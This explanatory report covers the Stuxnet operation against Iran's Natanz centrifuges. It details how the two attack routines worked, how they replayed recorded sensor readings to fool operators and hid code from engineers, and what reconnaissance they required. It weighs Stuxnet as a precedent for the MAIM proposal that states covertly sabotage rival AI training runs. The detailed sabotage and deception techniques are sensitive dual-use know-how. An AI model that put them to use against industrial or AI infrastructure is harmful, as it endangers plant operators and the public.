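# Stuxnet as a model for sabotaging AI compute: what it required, what it achieved and what would carry over

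## Natanz, the Stuxnet operation and the proposal to sabotage AI projects

Stuxnet, a computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine), sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz between about 2007 and 2010. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither has admitted to it. *Fully Operational* (2025), the journalist Kim Zetter's testimony to a US congressional subcommittee, describes it as the first known malicious code designed to damage the equipment that computers control. Earlier attacks had stolen data or harmed the computers themselves.

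*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter each other from pursuing the most dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, and it likens covert sabotage to Stuxnet. Judging that comparison requires knowing what the worm attacked and what a saboteur of AI would attack instead.

### Enrichment and the IR-1 centrifuge

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, variants of the element that differ slightly in weight. Less than one per cent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in ordinary reactors and in uranium bombs. Enrichment raises that share to a few per cent in the low-enriched uranium used by light-water power reactors, and to about 90 per cent in weapons-grade material. When Stuxnet came to light, most of the 4,000 to 5,000 centrifuges at Natanz were making only low-enriched uranium, but, as *Stuxnet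 and the Future of Cyber War* (Farwell and Rohozinski, 2011) pointed out, the same machines could make material for weapons. That is why other governments worried about the plant regardless of what it was producing.

A centrifuge sorts the isotopes by weight. The plant turns its uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feeds it into a rotor, a tall thin cylinder that spins about 63,000 times a minute in Iran's first-generation model, the IR-1. The heavier molecules move towards the wall, which leaves the gas nearer the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. Separate pipes draw off the richer gas (the product) and the poorer gas (the tails). The rotor has to hold a high, even speed for long stretches, because the isotopes mix again if it slows, and it has to work in a near vacuum. Ralph Langner, a German control-systems specialist, explains in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that even a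 slight rise in pressure upsets the separation, a moderate rise lets in more gas and strains the rotor, and at about 100 millibar, at room temperature, the gas turns solid.

One machine enriches the gas only a little, so plants pipe many together into a cascade. Until 2012 Iran used 164 centrifuges per cascade, grouped into 15 stages. Each stage passes its product one way along the cascade and its tails the other. Fresh gas entered at the tenth stage, which had 24 machines, and the stages tapered from there to two machines at one end and four at the other. In *Stuxnet 0.5*, McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues report finding a list of these stage sizes in the malware. All the machines in a stage share the same pipes, so if several shut down, pressure rises in the rest.

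The IR-1 centrifuge often had problems. Langner traces it to a European design of the late 1960s or early 1970s that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan stole. Iran may have had reliability problems as early as 1987, when it began experimenting with cast-off centrifuges from Khan's network, and Khan later remarked that the Iranians had made no progress in 15 years. The rotor vibrates at several critical speeds below its working speed. It passes through them every time it starts or stops, and any pass can break it. Zetter adds that Iran's machines had material defects. Langner judged from the reports of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, that the IR-1 did at best half the work it could do in theory. He thinks Iran probably ran it at reduced pressure to spare the rotors.

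Iran made up for this by building centrifuges faster than they broke. It also built a protection system that let a cascade keep running when machines failed. Three fast valves could isolate a vibrating centrifuge from its neighbours, and technicians replaced it while the others kept spinning. If too many machines in a stage were out at once, another valve released the excess gas. Press photographs of President Ahmadinejad's visit in 2008 show a control-room screen with two grey dots, each marking a centrifuge out of service, which apparently nobody thought necessary to hide.

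Sabotage is easier to hide in a plant where machines often break, but its effects are also harder to measure afterwards. Langner allows that the problems visible in the IAEA's 2009 reports could, in theory, have had some other cause. Iran replaced about 1,000 IR-1s in late 2009 or early 2010. In a December 2010 analysis, the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, noted that IR-1s often broke, but not usually on that scale. It called Stuxnet a "reasonable explanation" without claiming proof. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (D'Ascanio, 2015), a teaching case for the Red Cross, reprints part of the analysis.

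### The operation, 2005 to 2012

Most of the dates come from researchers at the US security company Symantec, who analysed the malware. *W32 Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) is based on versions that the attackers released in 2009 and 2010. McDonald and colleagues later recognised an older version, 0.5, in a file that somebody had sent to a public malware-scanning service in 2007. No antivirus company had understood it at the time.

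| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3 November 2005 | Someone registers the internet servers that version 0.5 will contact | McDonald and colleagues |
| 15 November 2007 | An unidentified person submits version 0.5 to the scanning service | McDonald and colleagues |
| 22 June 2009 | The attackers compile version 1.001 (turn its source code into a runnable program); it infects its first known target about 12 hours later | Falliere and colleagues |
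| 4 July 2009 | Version 0.5 reaches its built-in date to stop spreading | McDonald and colleagues |
| 1 March and 14 April 2010 | The attackers compile versions 1.100 and 1.101 | McDonald and colleagues |
| 17 June 2010 | VirusBlokAda, an antivirus company in Belarus, reports the worm | Falliere and colleagues |
| 2 August 2010 | Microsoft closes the hole in Windows that let the 2010 versions spread by USB stick | Falliere and colleagues |
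| 24 June 2012 | The later versions reach their built-in date to stop spreading | McDonald and colleagues |

The earliest dates in this outline are the least certain. A server registration in 2005 suggests that planning had begun, which is how McDonald and colleagues read it, but it does not show that working malware existed. Most of the code in version 0.5 carries dates around 2001, which look unreliable. Zetter puts the first infection at Natanz in late 2007, and the scanning-service sample is consistent with that date but does not prove it. The later record is also incomplete, since Symantec knows of further versions that nobody has recovered.

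Version 0.5 closed valves to raise the gas pressure, but later versions changed the speed of the rotors instead. The attackers also made the later versions spread far more aggressively, which Zetter blames for the worm's discovery. By the end of September 2010 Falliere and colleagues had counted roughly 100,000 infected computers, about 60 per cent of them in Iran. They traced 12,000 of the infections to five organisations where the attackers had first planted the worm, all with a presence in Iran. The worm's end date of June 2012 mattered little by then, because Microsoft had released its patch nearly two years earlier.

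### Who was responsible

The code gave much clearer evidence of the target than of who wrote it. In early 2011 Farwell and Rohozinski wrote that there was still no proof of who had mounted the attack, and they saw circumstantial links to freelance programmers in Russia. The usual attribution rests mainly on a report by David Sanger in the *New York Times* of 1 June 2012, which D'Ascanio reprints in abridged form. Sanger reported that the operation was code-named Olympic Games, that President George W. Bush's administration took it up in 2006, that the US National Security Agency and a secret Israeli unit wrote the worm, and that President Obama sped up the attacks and let them continue after the worm escaped from Natanz in the summer of 2010.

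Sanger said his account was based on 18 months of interviews with current and former American, European and Israeli officials, in a passage quoted by the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2012). None of them would let him use their names. The law professor Jack Goldsmith (2012), in *Sanger Attributes Stuxnet to United States and Israel*, pointed out their anonymity on the day of publication but still thought the attribution credible. Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012) set Sanger's story beside one in the *Washington Post* by Ellen Nakashima and Joby Warrick, whose officials also named the United States and Israel. The agreement between the two stories is some evidence for the attribution, but weaker evidence than a document would be, because the reporters may have interviewed some of the same people.

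Some of Sanger's details fit badly with other evidence. He dates the idea to 2006, but the servers were registered before then. His officials also said that the attack that destroyed nearly 1,000 centrifuges came a few weeks after the worm escaped in the summer of 2010, whereas the Institute for Science and International Security dates the removal of about that many to the previous winter. The head of Iran's atomic agency, Ali Akbar Salehi, supported the earlier timing when he said in November 2010 that a virus had reached the country's nuclear sites "one year and several months ago". I would not rely on the 2012 account for what the worm broke, or when. It is better evidence of who ran the operation, since an official could easily misdate an attack by half a year but could hardly be mistaken about which governments were responsible.

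In 2026 the Washington broadcaster WTOP reported that nobody had openly claimed responsibility for Stuxnet. Iran has conceded some damage. Ahmadinejad said in 2010 that hostile software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges".

### GPU clusters and training runs

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that performs many simple calculations at once. Engineers first designed it to draw images, but it also suits the arithmetic behind modern AI. Developers build large models on GPU clusters, which are thousands of these chips linked by a network fast enough for them to work on one problem together. A cluster sits in a datacentre with storage, a large power supply and cooling equipment. Hendrycks and colleagues note that few companies can make chips good enough for the leading models, and that large datacentres hold most of the world's AI computing.

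Such a cluster carries out training runs, which adjust a model's weights, the very long list of numbers that makes up the model. The weights start out more or less random. The cluster feeds the model a batch of examples, measures how far off its predictions are, calculates how to change each weight to reduce the error, and makes a small change. It repeats this for weeks or months. The chips divide the work and combine their results as they go, so a fault in one part can hold up the rest. At intervals the software saves a checkpoint, a copy of the unfinished model from which the run can restart. The finished product is a computer file containing the final weights. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the outcome of a run is hard to predict even without bugs, and they expect this to help hide sabotage, much as the IR-1's frequent breakdowns did at Natanz.

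### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang gave the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, to a form of deterrence modelled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data.

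Their argument starts from a state that races for AI far more capable than anyone else's. If it loses control of the system, its rivals are in danger, and if it keeps control they are at its mercy. Either way they have reason to stop the project before it finishes. Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to work upwards through increasingly open measures:

- espionage, to learn what the rival is building and where it is vulnerable;
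- covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with the model, its training data or the factories that make the chips, or hackers quietly degrade the training so that the finished model disappoints;
- overt cyberattacks on a datacentre's cooling or on nearby power plants;
- physical strikes on datacentres, which the three authors think will probably be unnecessary;
- wider hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

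They doubt that a state could protect its AI project. No datacentre above ground can currently withstand hypersonic missiles, they argue, and building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as a normal build and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still reach it there. They conclude that any state can expect to lose its project if even one rival finds the risk unacceptable. They say MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep the arrangement stable, they want governments to spell out the escalation ladder, improve their ability to attack AI projects by cyber means, build datacentres far from cities, and accept inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from everyday AI services. They do not intend the stand-off to last for decades.

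The MAIM proposal mentions Stuxnet at the covert stage, in a single sentence that calls such sabotage "akin to" the attempt on Iran's enrichment programme. The methods are similar, since in both cases the victim is supposed to see poor results and blame its own engineering. But the attackers at Natanz wanted Iran to know nothing, whereas deterrence under MAIM depends on every side knowing that the others are ready to act. Stuxnet also does not obviously support the claim that sabotage is relatively easy. According to Zetter, the attackers needed expert knowledge of the control software, the centrifuges' materials and the enrichment process, as well as an insider to carry in the code.

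Natanz has also been through the more violent part of the ladder, as one of the sites the United States struck during the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran. By then Iran had accumulated roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Former Mossad chief claims agents visited Iran’s underground Fordow nuclear site*. Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, apart from one at Isfahan whose condition the inspectors do not know. The IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, has since told the UN Security Council that his agency sees no sign of rebuilding, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran hasn’t attempted to repair nuclear facilities* (2026). The worm may still have achieved its purpose, which, as Zetter understands it, was to slow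 enrichment and buy time for diplomacy. But a government that tries covert sabotage can still face the choice of a physical attack years later.

Stuxnet's usefulness as a precedent for threatening or defending an AI project depends on which of its requirements and results apply to sabotage in general and which were specific to Natanz.

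## How Stuxnet's two attack routines damaged centrifuges

Stuxnet had two routines for damaging centrifuges. The pressure attack, active in version 0.5, trapped gas inside the cascades. The speed attack, active in the 2009 and 2010 versions, spun the rotors too fast and then, a month later, slowed them almost to a stop. Early accounts dealt almost entirely with the speed attack. In *Stuxnet's Secret Twin*, Langner (2013) called the pressure attack about an order of magnitude more complex and considered it more dangerous.

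### Three layers

Langner's full study divides both attacks into three layers. The code spreads through the IT layer, which consists of ordinary computers, networks and USB sticks. It changes what the industrial controllers do on the control layer, and this causes damage on the physical layer, which includes the valves, motors and rotors. An attacker needs a different kind of weakness on each layer.

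On the IT layer the weakness is usually a programming error, such as the holes in Windows that the later versions exploited. On the control layer, Stuxnet used the controller's intended functions. An industrial controller has no screen or keyboard. It repeats a short cycle of reading its sensors, working through its program and setting valves or motors. Engineers write the program on a laptop and load it into the controller. Stuxnet loaded extra code by the same route, and that code relied on functions that Siemens, the manufacturer, had built in on purpose. Because these functions were part of the product, they could not be patched as quickly as a programming error. Langner's *Stuxnet und die Folgen* (2017), a revised German edition of his study, adds that the code deleted nothing and stole nothing from the controllers, because the attackers needed a controller in perfect working order to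 disturb the plant. Antivirus analysts could follow the Windows code, but they struggled with the payload, which ran on unfamiliar machines.

The IR-1 centrifuge's physical weakness was its fragile rotor, and Langner argues that the design of the attack must have started there. At Natanz, the Cascade Protection System controlled the gas pressure and the Centrifuge Drive System controlled the rotor's speed, so the attackers targeted these two systems. In his account, the software work began only after they had chosen these targets.

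### The pressure attack

The Cascade Protection System kept Iran's cascades running when centrifuges failed. Siemens S7-417 controllers ran it, each handling the valves and pressure sensors of up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges.

Once the attack code was in an S7-417, it sat between the controller's own program and the wiring to the sensors and valves. For weeks it passed every signal along unchanged. When the plant met a set of conditions, the code recorded the sensor readings for 21 seconds and then played the recording back to the controller's program in a loop. The program kept running on these readings, and the code discarded the commands the program sent to the valves. Operators in the control room saw a normal cascade on their screens. Langner thinks the press made too much of the false screens and that the false readings inside the controller mattered more, because the automatic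 protection acted on them.

The code then closed the three isolation valves on each of 110 of the 164 centrifuges in a cascade, leaving 54 connected, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5*. Symantec's 2011 dossier, by Falliere and colleagues, describes how the isolated machines were distributed, based on a disabled copy of the routine that later versions still carried. The code isolated every machine in the first two and last two stages, between half and five-sixths of the machines in most other stages, and none in the tenth stage, where fresh gas enters. Gas kept flowing in but could no longer leave at either end, so the pressure rose in the machines that were still connected.

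The attack also had to keep the relief valves shut. Each stage had one, and a small separate pressure controller opened it whenever the pressure passed a set limit, without waiting for the S7-417. These controllers also had displays, where a passing technician could have seen the pressure rising. Langner believes the code changed the calibration that converts each sensor's raw signal into a pressure figure, so that any pressure, however high, would have read as normal. The relief valves would then have stayed shut and the displays would have looked right. He inferred this from the attack code and pictures of the plant, and he admits that some uncertainty remains.

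McDonald and colleagues call these auxiliary valves and think they controlled the flow into and out of each stage. Langner replied that the first 15 were relief valves, because a control-room screen filmed in 2010 shows arrows leading from the centrifuges to a separate collecting pipe. The screen is good evidence for what the valves did, but his reading is hard to reconcile with McDonald and colleagues' report that, towards the end, the code opened all the auxiliary valves, except those near the feed, for three minutes. If most of them were relief valves, this would have let gas out, whereas in Langner's account they stayed closed throughout. In both accounts, the pressure rose beforehand.

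The attack was short. After closing the centrifuge valves, the code waited up to about two hours for the pressure to change. It then spent three minutes on the auxiliary valves, blocked further changes for six minutes, reset itself and began waiting again. McDonald and colleagues estimate that the next wait lasted roughly 30 days.

### Wear or destruction

The attackers could have left the valves closed until the gas turned solid, which Langner estimates would have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges for each infected controller. Instead the code monitored the centrifuges closely, stopped the attack, and repeated it weeks later. Langner concludes that it was meant to strain the rotors so that they broke early, though not necessarily during an attack. A rotor that broke two weeks after an attack would have looked like an ordinary IR-1 failure.

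He gives three reasons why the attackers chose gradual wear over sudden destruction. If hundreds of centrifuges had broken at once, Iranian engineers would have found the cause fairly easily. Iran could also have replaced the machines, since in the summer of 2010 it was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in storage. Pakistan lost about 4,000 to an earthquake in 1981 and still built a bomb. Unexplained failures would also demoralize the engineers and make them doubt a control system they already found hard to manage.

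The stopping conditions fit less well with Langner's claim that the attackers took great care to avoid catastrophic damage. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, the attack would stop if the pressure near the feed stage reached five times its normal value. The institute estimated the normal pressure at the wall of an IR-1 rotor at perhaps 20 to 30 torr, or about 27 to 40 millibar. If the wall pressure rose in proportion, it would reach roughly 130 to 200 millibar, above the 100 or so at which the gas solidifies. Symantec also warned, in its summary of version 0.5, that the gas could solidify at five times the normal pressure. The attackers may have expected the vibration readings or the time limit to end the attack sooner, or they may have been prepared to lose a cascade now and then. The monthly repetition is good evidence that they planned a long campaign, but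 weaker evidence for Langner's claim.

It is unclear whether the pressure attack did any harm at Natanz. Langner thinks it is unlikely to have failed completely, because international inspectors found more uranium hexafluoride than usual in the plant's dump system, the tanks and pipes that receive gas from the relief valves, as he would expect after such an attack. But the protection system also sent gas there when too many centrifuges in a stage failed for ordinary reasons, so a run of bad rotors could also explain the excess.

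### The speed attack

The speed attack targeted the centrifuges' motors instead of the valves. Each centrifuge at Natanz had its own motor, and a frequency converter, which is a programmable power supply, set the motor's speed by changing the frequency of its current. One Siemens S7-315, a much smaller controller than the S7-417, controlled all the converters in a cascade. One hertz corresponds to 60 revolutions per minute, so the IR-1's nominal speed of 63,000 revolutions per minute requires 1,050 hertz.

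After infecting an S7-315 the code counted readings from the converters until it had seen about 13 days of normal running. It waited another two hours and then ran the first of two sequences. Symantec's dossier gives the frequencies for one make of converter:

| Phase | Frequency | Rotor speed (revolutions per minute) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running before the first attack | 807 to 1,210 hertz | 48,420 to 72,600 | about 13 days |
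| Overspeed | 1,410 hertz | 84,600 | 15 minutes |
| Normal running | 807 to 1,210 hertz | 48,420 to 72,600 | about 27 days |
| Slowdown and return to speed | 2 hertz, then 1,064 hertz | 120, then 63,840 | 50 minutes |
| Normal running, after which the overspeed phase comes round again | 807 to 1,210 hertz | 48,420 to 72,600 | about 27 days |

The overspeed sequence pressed the gas harder against the rotor wall. It ran the rotors at 84,600 revolutions per minute, about a third faster than the speed Khan gave for the machine. The margin may have been wider, because Langner worked out from a 2017 video of Natanz that the machines there ran at about 59,000 revolutions per minute, though Iran may have used a different speed in 2009. The slowdown sequence took every rotor down through its critical speeds, at which it vibrates strongly, and then back up through them. A sudden stop would have broken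 the rotors, but Langner thinks the converters would have braked them gently. He also doubts that the first overspeed run destroyed many machines, since the attackers would probably not have scheduled a second sequence for a month later if they expected few centrifuges to be left.

The attackers also left the Cascade Protection System switched on, so it could still isolate a machine whose rotor cracked. Langner treats this as further evidence that they did not want mass destruction, because they could have disabled the system with a small piece of the pressure attack. However, an isolated centrifuge could not slow down until the sequence ended, because its drive controller had stopped running its own program.

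Analysts disagree about how the attack hid the changes in speed. Symantec's dossier reports that Stuxnet recorded the earlier frequencies and played them back to the monitoring software during an attack. Langner calls this the most common technical mistake about Stuxnet and says that only the pressure attack used playback. He argues that the controller's normal program stopped during the speed attack, so the stored speeds kept their last values and any screen that displayed them showed a steady, plausible number. On either account an operator would have seen nothing wrong. If Langner is right, the deception took the attackers almost no work, because centrifuges are supposed to run at a constant speed and an unchanging reading would have looked normal.

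Stuxnet also hid its code from engineers. If someone used an infected computer to read the program back from a controller, the worm supplied a clean copy and left its own code off the list of program blocks. The speed attack was still easier to detect than the pressure attack. Langner points out that the interruption lasted up to an hour, and that an experienced engineer who suspected the drives would eventually have found it. The code could also start the sequence on several cascades at once, and staff without ear protection would have heard hundreds of centrifuges slowing down and speeding up. Infected monitoring computers queried the controllers every five seconds for data that should not have been there, and Langner's laboratory noticed this traffic within hours. A former member of Iran's computer emergency team told him that the team did no testing of its own in 2010 and was following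 his blog.

### What the code checked first

In the summer of 2010 Langner's team let Stuxnet loose on a few Siemens controllers in its laboratory. The worm queried them briefly and then left them alone. It loaded attack code only after the team had tricked it into treating the laboratory as its intended target. McDonald and colleagues list the conditions for the pressure attack, and Symantec's dossier lists those for the speed attack:

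| Check | Pressure attack | Speed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Siemens S7-417 | Siemens S7-315 with a particular network module |
| Equipment | Device labels in the Natanz pattern; 163 or 164 centrifuge valves per cascade, in up to 15 stages of set sizes | At least 33 frequency converters made by Vacon of Finland or Fararo Paya of Tehran |
| Current state | Valves unchanged over 300 successive readings; most pressures within an expected range; between three and seven of the first 21 auxiliary valves opened in the past two days | Converters running between 807 and 1,210 hertz |
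| Running time | One cascade in operation for more than 35 days, or all of them for more than 297 days in total; each cascade up for at least three days or shut down | About 13 days of normal readings, then two hours |

The pressure attack relied heavily on labels to identify its targets. Engineers name every valve and sensor in a controller's project files, and the code read those names. For instance, a valve on centrifuge 160 of the eighth cascade in module A21 could appear as PV-A21-8-160. The code accepted modules A21 to A28, which covers the modules publicly described at Natanz, and up to 18 cascades in each. It scored the cascades by how well they matched and attacked the best six. Whenever engineers loaded a new program into the controller, the code repeated all these checks.

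A modest change to the plant could therefore have disabled the pressure attack. Ten extra centrifuges in a cascade would have taken it beyond the 164 that the code allowed for. Renaming the valves would also have worked, as would restarting the cascades so often that none built up the required running time. In most of these cases the code would have done nothing, because it contained many tests for errors and abandoned the attack when one failed. Langner also saw a risk that the controller's program would crash, which would have been worse for the attackers because Iranian engineers would quickly have noticed. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades, which he says would have made the attack useless. While the attack was running, the plant's construction helped the attackers, because the pipes between the stages were welded and changing the shape of a cascade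 required major pipework.

The speed attack tolerated much more variation in the plant. It did not depend on stages, labels or the exact number of centrifuges. It needed 33 suitable converters, and a cascade had 164 drives, so Iran could have rearranged most of the plant without affecting the attack. Switching to a third make of converter would have stopped it. So would running the rotors below about 48,000 revolutions per minute, though separation would have been much poorer. Waterworks, gas pipelines and ventilation systems also use frequency converters, so Stuxnet had to rely on the converters' makers and speed range to avoid attacking other people's machinery.

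### From the complex attack to the simple one

The attackers began with the complex pressure attack and later moved to the simpler speed attack. In 2010, Langner's team first guessed that the two routines ran together, with the pressure attack disabling the protection system while the rotors changed speed, but the code contained no coordination between them. The team then assumed that the speed attack came first and the pressure attack was its more ambitious successor, since software usually grows more complicated. The copy of the pressure attack in the later versions seemed to fit, because Symantec's analysts had found a function missing from it and thought it unfinished. Symantec later reported that the same routine was complete and working in version 0.5, an earlier version.

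McDonald and colleagues suggest that version 0.5 did not completely meet the attackers' goals. Langner allows that the pressure attack may have achieved nothing or broken machines only by accident, or that someone may have wanted to try something new. But he prefers the explanation that the campaign's priorities changed along with the people in charge. He argues that by 2009 the attackers had realised this was the first field test of a new kind of weapon, one that would matter long after Iran's programme. In his view, they worried less about being caught because discovery would end the operation but also show the world what the United States could do.

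He bases this on the code. The later versions used several Windows exploits that any competent antivirus analyst would recognise as extraordinary, and the speed attack suspended the controller's program in a way he considers crude. The later versions also still carried the disabled pressure attack, which gave researchers their best evidence of the target. McDonald and colleagues independently support part of his argument, having found that version 0.5 and the later versions came mainly from two bodies of code different enough to suggest different developers.

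The motive for the change is much less certain. The leftover code is weak evidence, because Langner himself has read it in two ways. In 2013 he called it poor operational security, but in 2017 he thought such skilled professionals could not have left it in by mistake, and described it as a small present to the people who would later analyse the worm. No document or named witness has confirmed that anyone wanted Stuxnet found, and practical reasons explain most of the facts. The pressure attack depended on an exact match with a plant that Iran was still altering, while the speed attack needed only the right converters at roughly the right speed. If the attackers could no longer get their code to the controllers by the old route, as Langner also suspects, they had a practical reason to use noisier methods of spreading. The dates also fit a routine replacement, since the first known version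 with the speed attack was ready 12 days before version 0.5 stopped spreading.

Version 0.5 stopped infecting new computers at its end date in July 2009, but controllers that already held the pressure attack could keep running it. Langner found nothing in the malware that could switch off the code in an infected controller, and wrote that the attackers could have stopped the attack only by asking the engineers at Natanz to reload their programs from a clean computer. Some cascades may have been under both attacks at once for part of 2009.

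## Reconnaissance: what the attackers had to know, and the roles of Flame and Duqu

The checks in Stuxnet's payload show what the attackers knew about Natanz. Looking for 164 centrifuges, or for one model of Siemens controller, made sense only if somebody had already learned that the plant used them. Engineers set up each controller differently, so Symantec's 2011 dossier supposed that the attackers first had to get the plant's schematics. It suggested that an insider or an earlier piece of malware might have stolen them, and labelled the whole scenario speculation. Researchers then found two espionage programs related to Stuxnet, Duqu in 2011 and Flame in 2012, and both looked like candidates for that earlier malware.

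### What the code's authors knew

No published document shows where the attackers learned any of these facts. The likely sources in the table are inferences from who could have known each fact and when.

| What they knew | How it shows in the code | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| The rotor's working speed and weaknesses | Attack frequencies far above and far below the normal speed | A. Q. Khan's 2004 confession; designs from his network |
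| Cascade layout | Sizes of all 15 stages; up to 18 cascades in each module | Khan's designs; inspectors' counts; Iranian building plans |
| Controllers | Checks for the S7-417, including its redundant version, and the S7-315 | Suppliers, contractors or stolen engineering files |
| Frequency converters | Commands for two makes, sent to six groups of converters | Suppliers or purchasing records |
| Valves and sensors | Naming scheme for each device; 21 pressure controllers per cascade | Stolen engineering files or a human source |
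| Normal operation | Expected pressures, running times and valve movements | Operating records, a former or current employee, or trials on a copy |

The facts about the centrifuge were the easiest to get. Khan gave the rotor speed in his confession, and Langner reports that Khan also supplied the floor plan, which arranges the machines of a cascade in four lines and 43 columns. The code accepts three numbering schemes for centrifuges, one of which uses a number from 1 to 43 followed by a letter from A to D. McDonald and colleagues took this to mean that each stage was divided into groups of four. The scheme also matches Khan's floor plan, which has 172 positions, eight of them empty, for 164 machines. The attackers may have accepted three schemes because they were unsure which one Iran's engineers would use.

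Langner had assumed that the plant's design was top secret, but he found that he could reconstruct much of it from Iranian television and the official pictures of President Ahmadinejad's visit. However, the images he dates are from 2008, 2010 and 2012, and version 0.5 had reached the public scanning service by November 2007, so the attackers must have learned what they needed for the pressure attack some other way. The footage also showed no Siemens controllers. Langner says that Iran kept their details secret even from the IAEA, so inspectors' reports could have supplied the number of cascades but not the controller models.

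Engineering files would have supplied far more. The pressure attack read its valve and sensor names from a project file, and a copy of that file taken from a contractor's laptop could have given the attackers the controller type, the naming scheme and the wiring. According to Zetter, an insider carried the code into the plant, and that person might also have carried documents out.

The relief valves are the best evidence that somebody had recent information from inside Iran's programme. Langner thinks Iran designed this part of the protection system itself, probably between 2003 and 2006, because Pakistan's centrifuges apparently never failed often enough to need it. If so, papers from Khan's network would not have described it. The attack also depended on the small pressure controllers that worked these valves, which Langner took as a sign that the intelligence behind it was very detailed.

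The code allowed almost no variation in the number of centrifuge valves, but it accepted two to 25 auxiliary valves, three to 30 pressure sensors on the stages, and zero to three flow sensors. Either the attackers knew less about the auxiliary valves and sensors, or they expected cascades to differ. The code also collected some information itself. Before an attack, it measured the normal pressure, then opened part of one cascade to get a low reading that it could replay later. It used built-in pressure figures only if the first measurement failed.

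One condition of the pressure attack was that a few of the auxiliary valves had opened in the previous two days. This condition is hard to explain from drawings or engineering files, because drawings do not show how often a valve opens in ordinary use. To know that, the attackers needed operating records, somebody who had worked with the cascades, or experiments of their own.

Langner argues that nobody could have obtained such knowledge only by studying the plant's network traffic and computer settings. He points instead to the people who had previously sabotaged Iran's programme by supplying it with doctored mechanical and electrical equipment. He notes that in the United States, countering nuclear proliferation is the job of the Department of Energy and, since 1994, the Central Intelligence Agency, though neither lists sabotage among its duties. Anyone able to slip faulty parts into Iran's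 orders would have known a good deal about what it was buying, which would explain how the code's developers knew about the two makes of converter. Langner also thinks the American date order in the control-room software points to developers used to American tools. That is weak evidence of a foreign supplier, because a programmer anywhere could have left a default setting unchanged.

### Flame

Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, disclosed Flame in May 2012. It found Flame while searching for a program that was deleting data across the Middle East, a search the UN's International Telecommunication Union had requested, according to Kaspersky's *The Flame*. CrySyS Lab, a university laboratory in Budapest that studied the same malware under another name, thought it might have been active for five to eight years or longer, which would date it to 2007 at the latest and perhaps to 2004 or earlier.

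Flame copied network traffic, took screenshots, logged keystrokes and recorded conversations through the microphones of infected computers. BBC News' *Flame* reported more than 600 specific targets, including individuals, businesses, universities and government systems. Kaspersky took over some of the internet addresses that Flame contacted and counted the computers that connected to them. Most were in Iran, with high numbers also in Israel and Palestine. BBC News added that the operators had a strong interest in drawings made with AutoCAD, a program that engineers use for technical plans. A plant's layout would appear in this kind of file.

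Kaspersky's *New investigation points to three new Flame-related malicious programs* (2012) reported that one Flame server received more than five gigabytes of data a week from over 5,000 machines. According to Computerwoche's *Flame malware may have siblings, study finds*, 3,702 different Iranian addresses connected in one week in the spring of 2012 to a server whose logs the operators had forgotten to delete. Soon after Flame's disclosure, some of the control computers sent infected machines a command to erase every trace of it.

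Kaspersky first said that Flame and Stuxnet were unrelated. It reversed this two weeks later, after re-examining an old sample. In October 2010 its automatic system had classified a file as a new variant of Stuxnet. Its analysts saw no resemblance, renamed the file and blamed the system. In 2012 they recognised it as an early Flame module, and found that the system had matched it to a component that existed only in the 2009 version of Stuxnet. Kaspersky's *Back to Stuxnet* lists the similarities, including the same routine for decoding text, the same unusual internal names and stretches of identical code.

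The shared module spread Stuxnet and did no spying. It copied Stuxnet onto USB sticks and, when someone plugged one into another computer, used a flaw in Windows to gain full control of that machine. The programmers built the module in February 2009, when the flaw was still a zero-day. Kaspersky thought Microsoft had probably patched it that June, but had not confirmed this. The 2010 versions of Stuxnet dropped the module because they had a new way to spread by USB stick.

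Kaspersky concluded that two independent teams had worked on separate code since 2007 or 2008 at the latest, and that one had passed source code to the other in 2009. It called the code behind the later Stuxnet versions "Tilded", because its developers liked file names starting with a tilde and a "d". A year later, McDonald and colleagues found that the newly discovered version 0.5 was partly based on Flame's code, and that the developers later rewrote the Flame components on the Tilded base. The two projects had therefore shared code by November 2007, more than a year before the module that first revealed the connection.

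### Duqu

CrySyS Lab also found Duqu, at an organisation in Europe, and alerted Symantec on 14 October 2011. Duqu gave its operators remote access to a computer and let them install other tools, including one that logged keystrokes, mapped the network and gathered details of the system. It contained no code for industrial controllers and did not spread by itself. In one case the attackers emailed a chosen victim a Word document that exploited a zero-day to install Duqu. By default Duqu deleted itself after 30 days.

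Symantec's *W32.Duqu* lists victims from at most six organisations in eight countries: France, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Ukraine, India, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam. Two of the organisations were in Iran. Other security companies reported cases in Austria, Hungary, Indonesia and Britain, and further ones in Iran. The first edition of *W32.Duqu*, in October 2011, described the targets as organisations such as makers of industrial control systems, and the November edition added organisations outside industry. In both editions, Symantec thought the operators wanted design documents that would help them attack somebody else later, but in the one case it describes, they do not seem to have got any sensitive data out.

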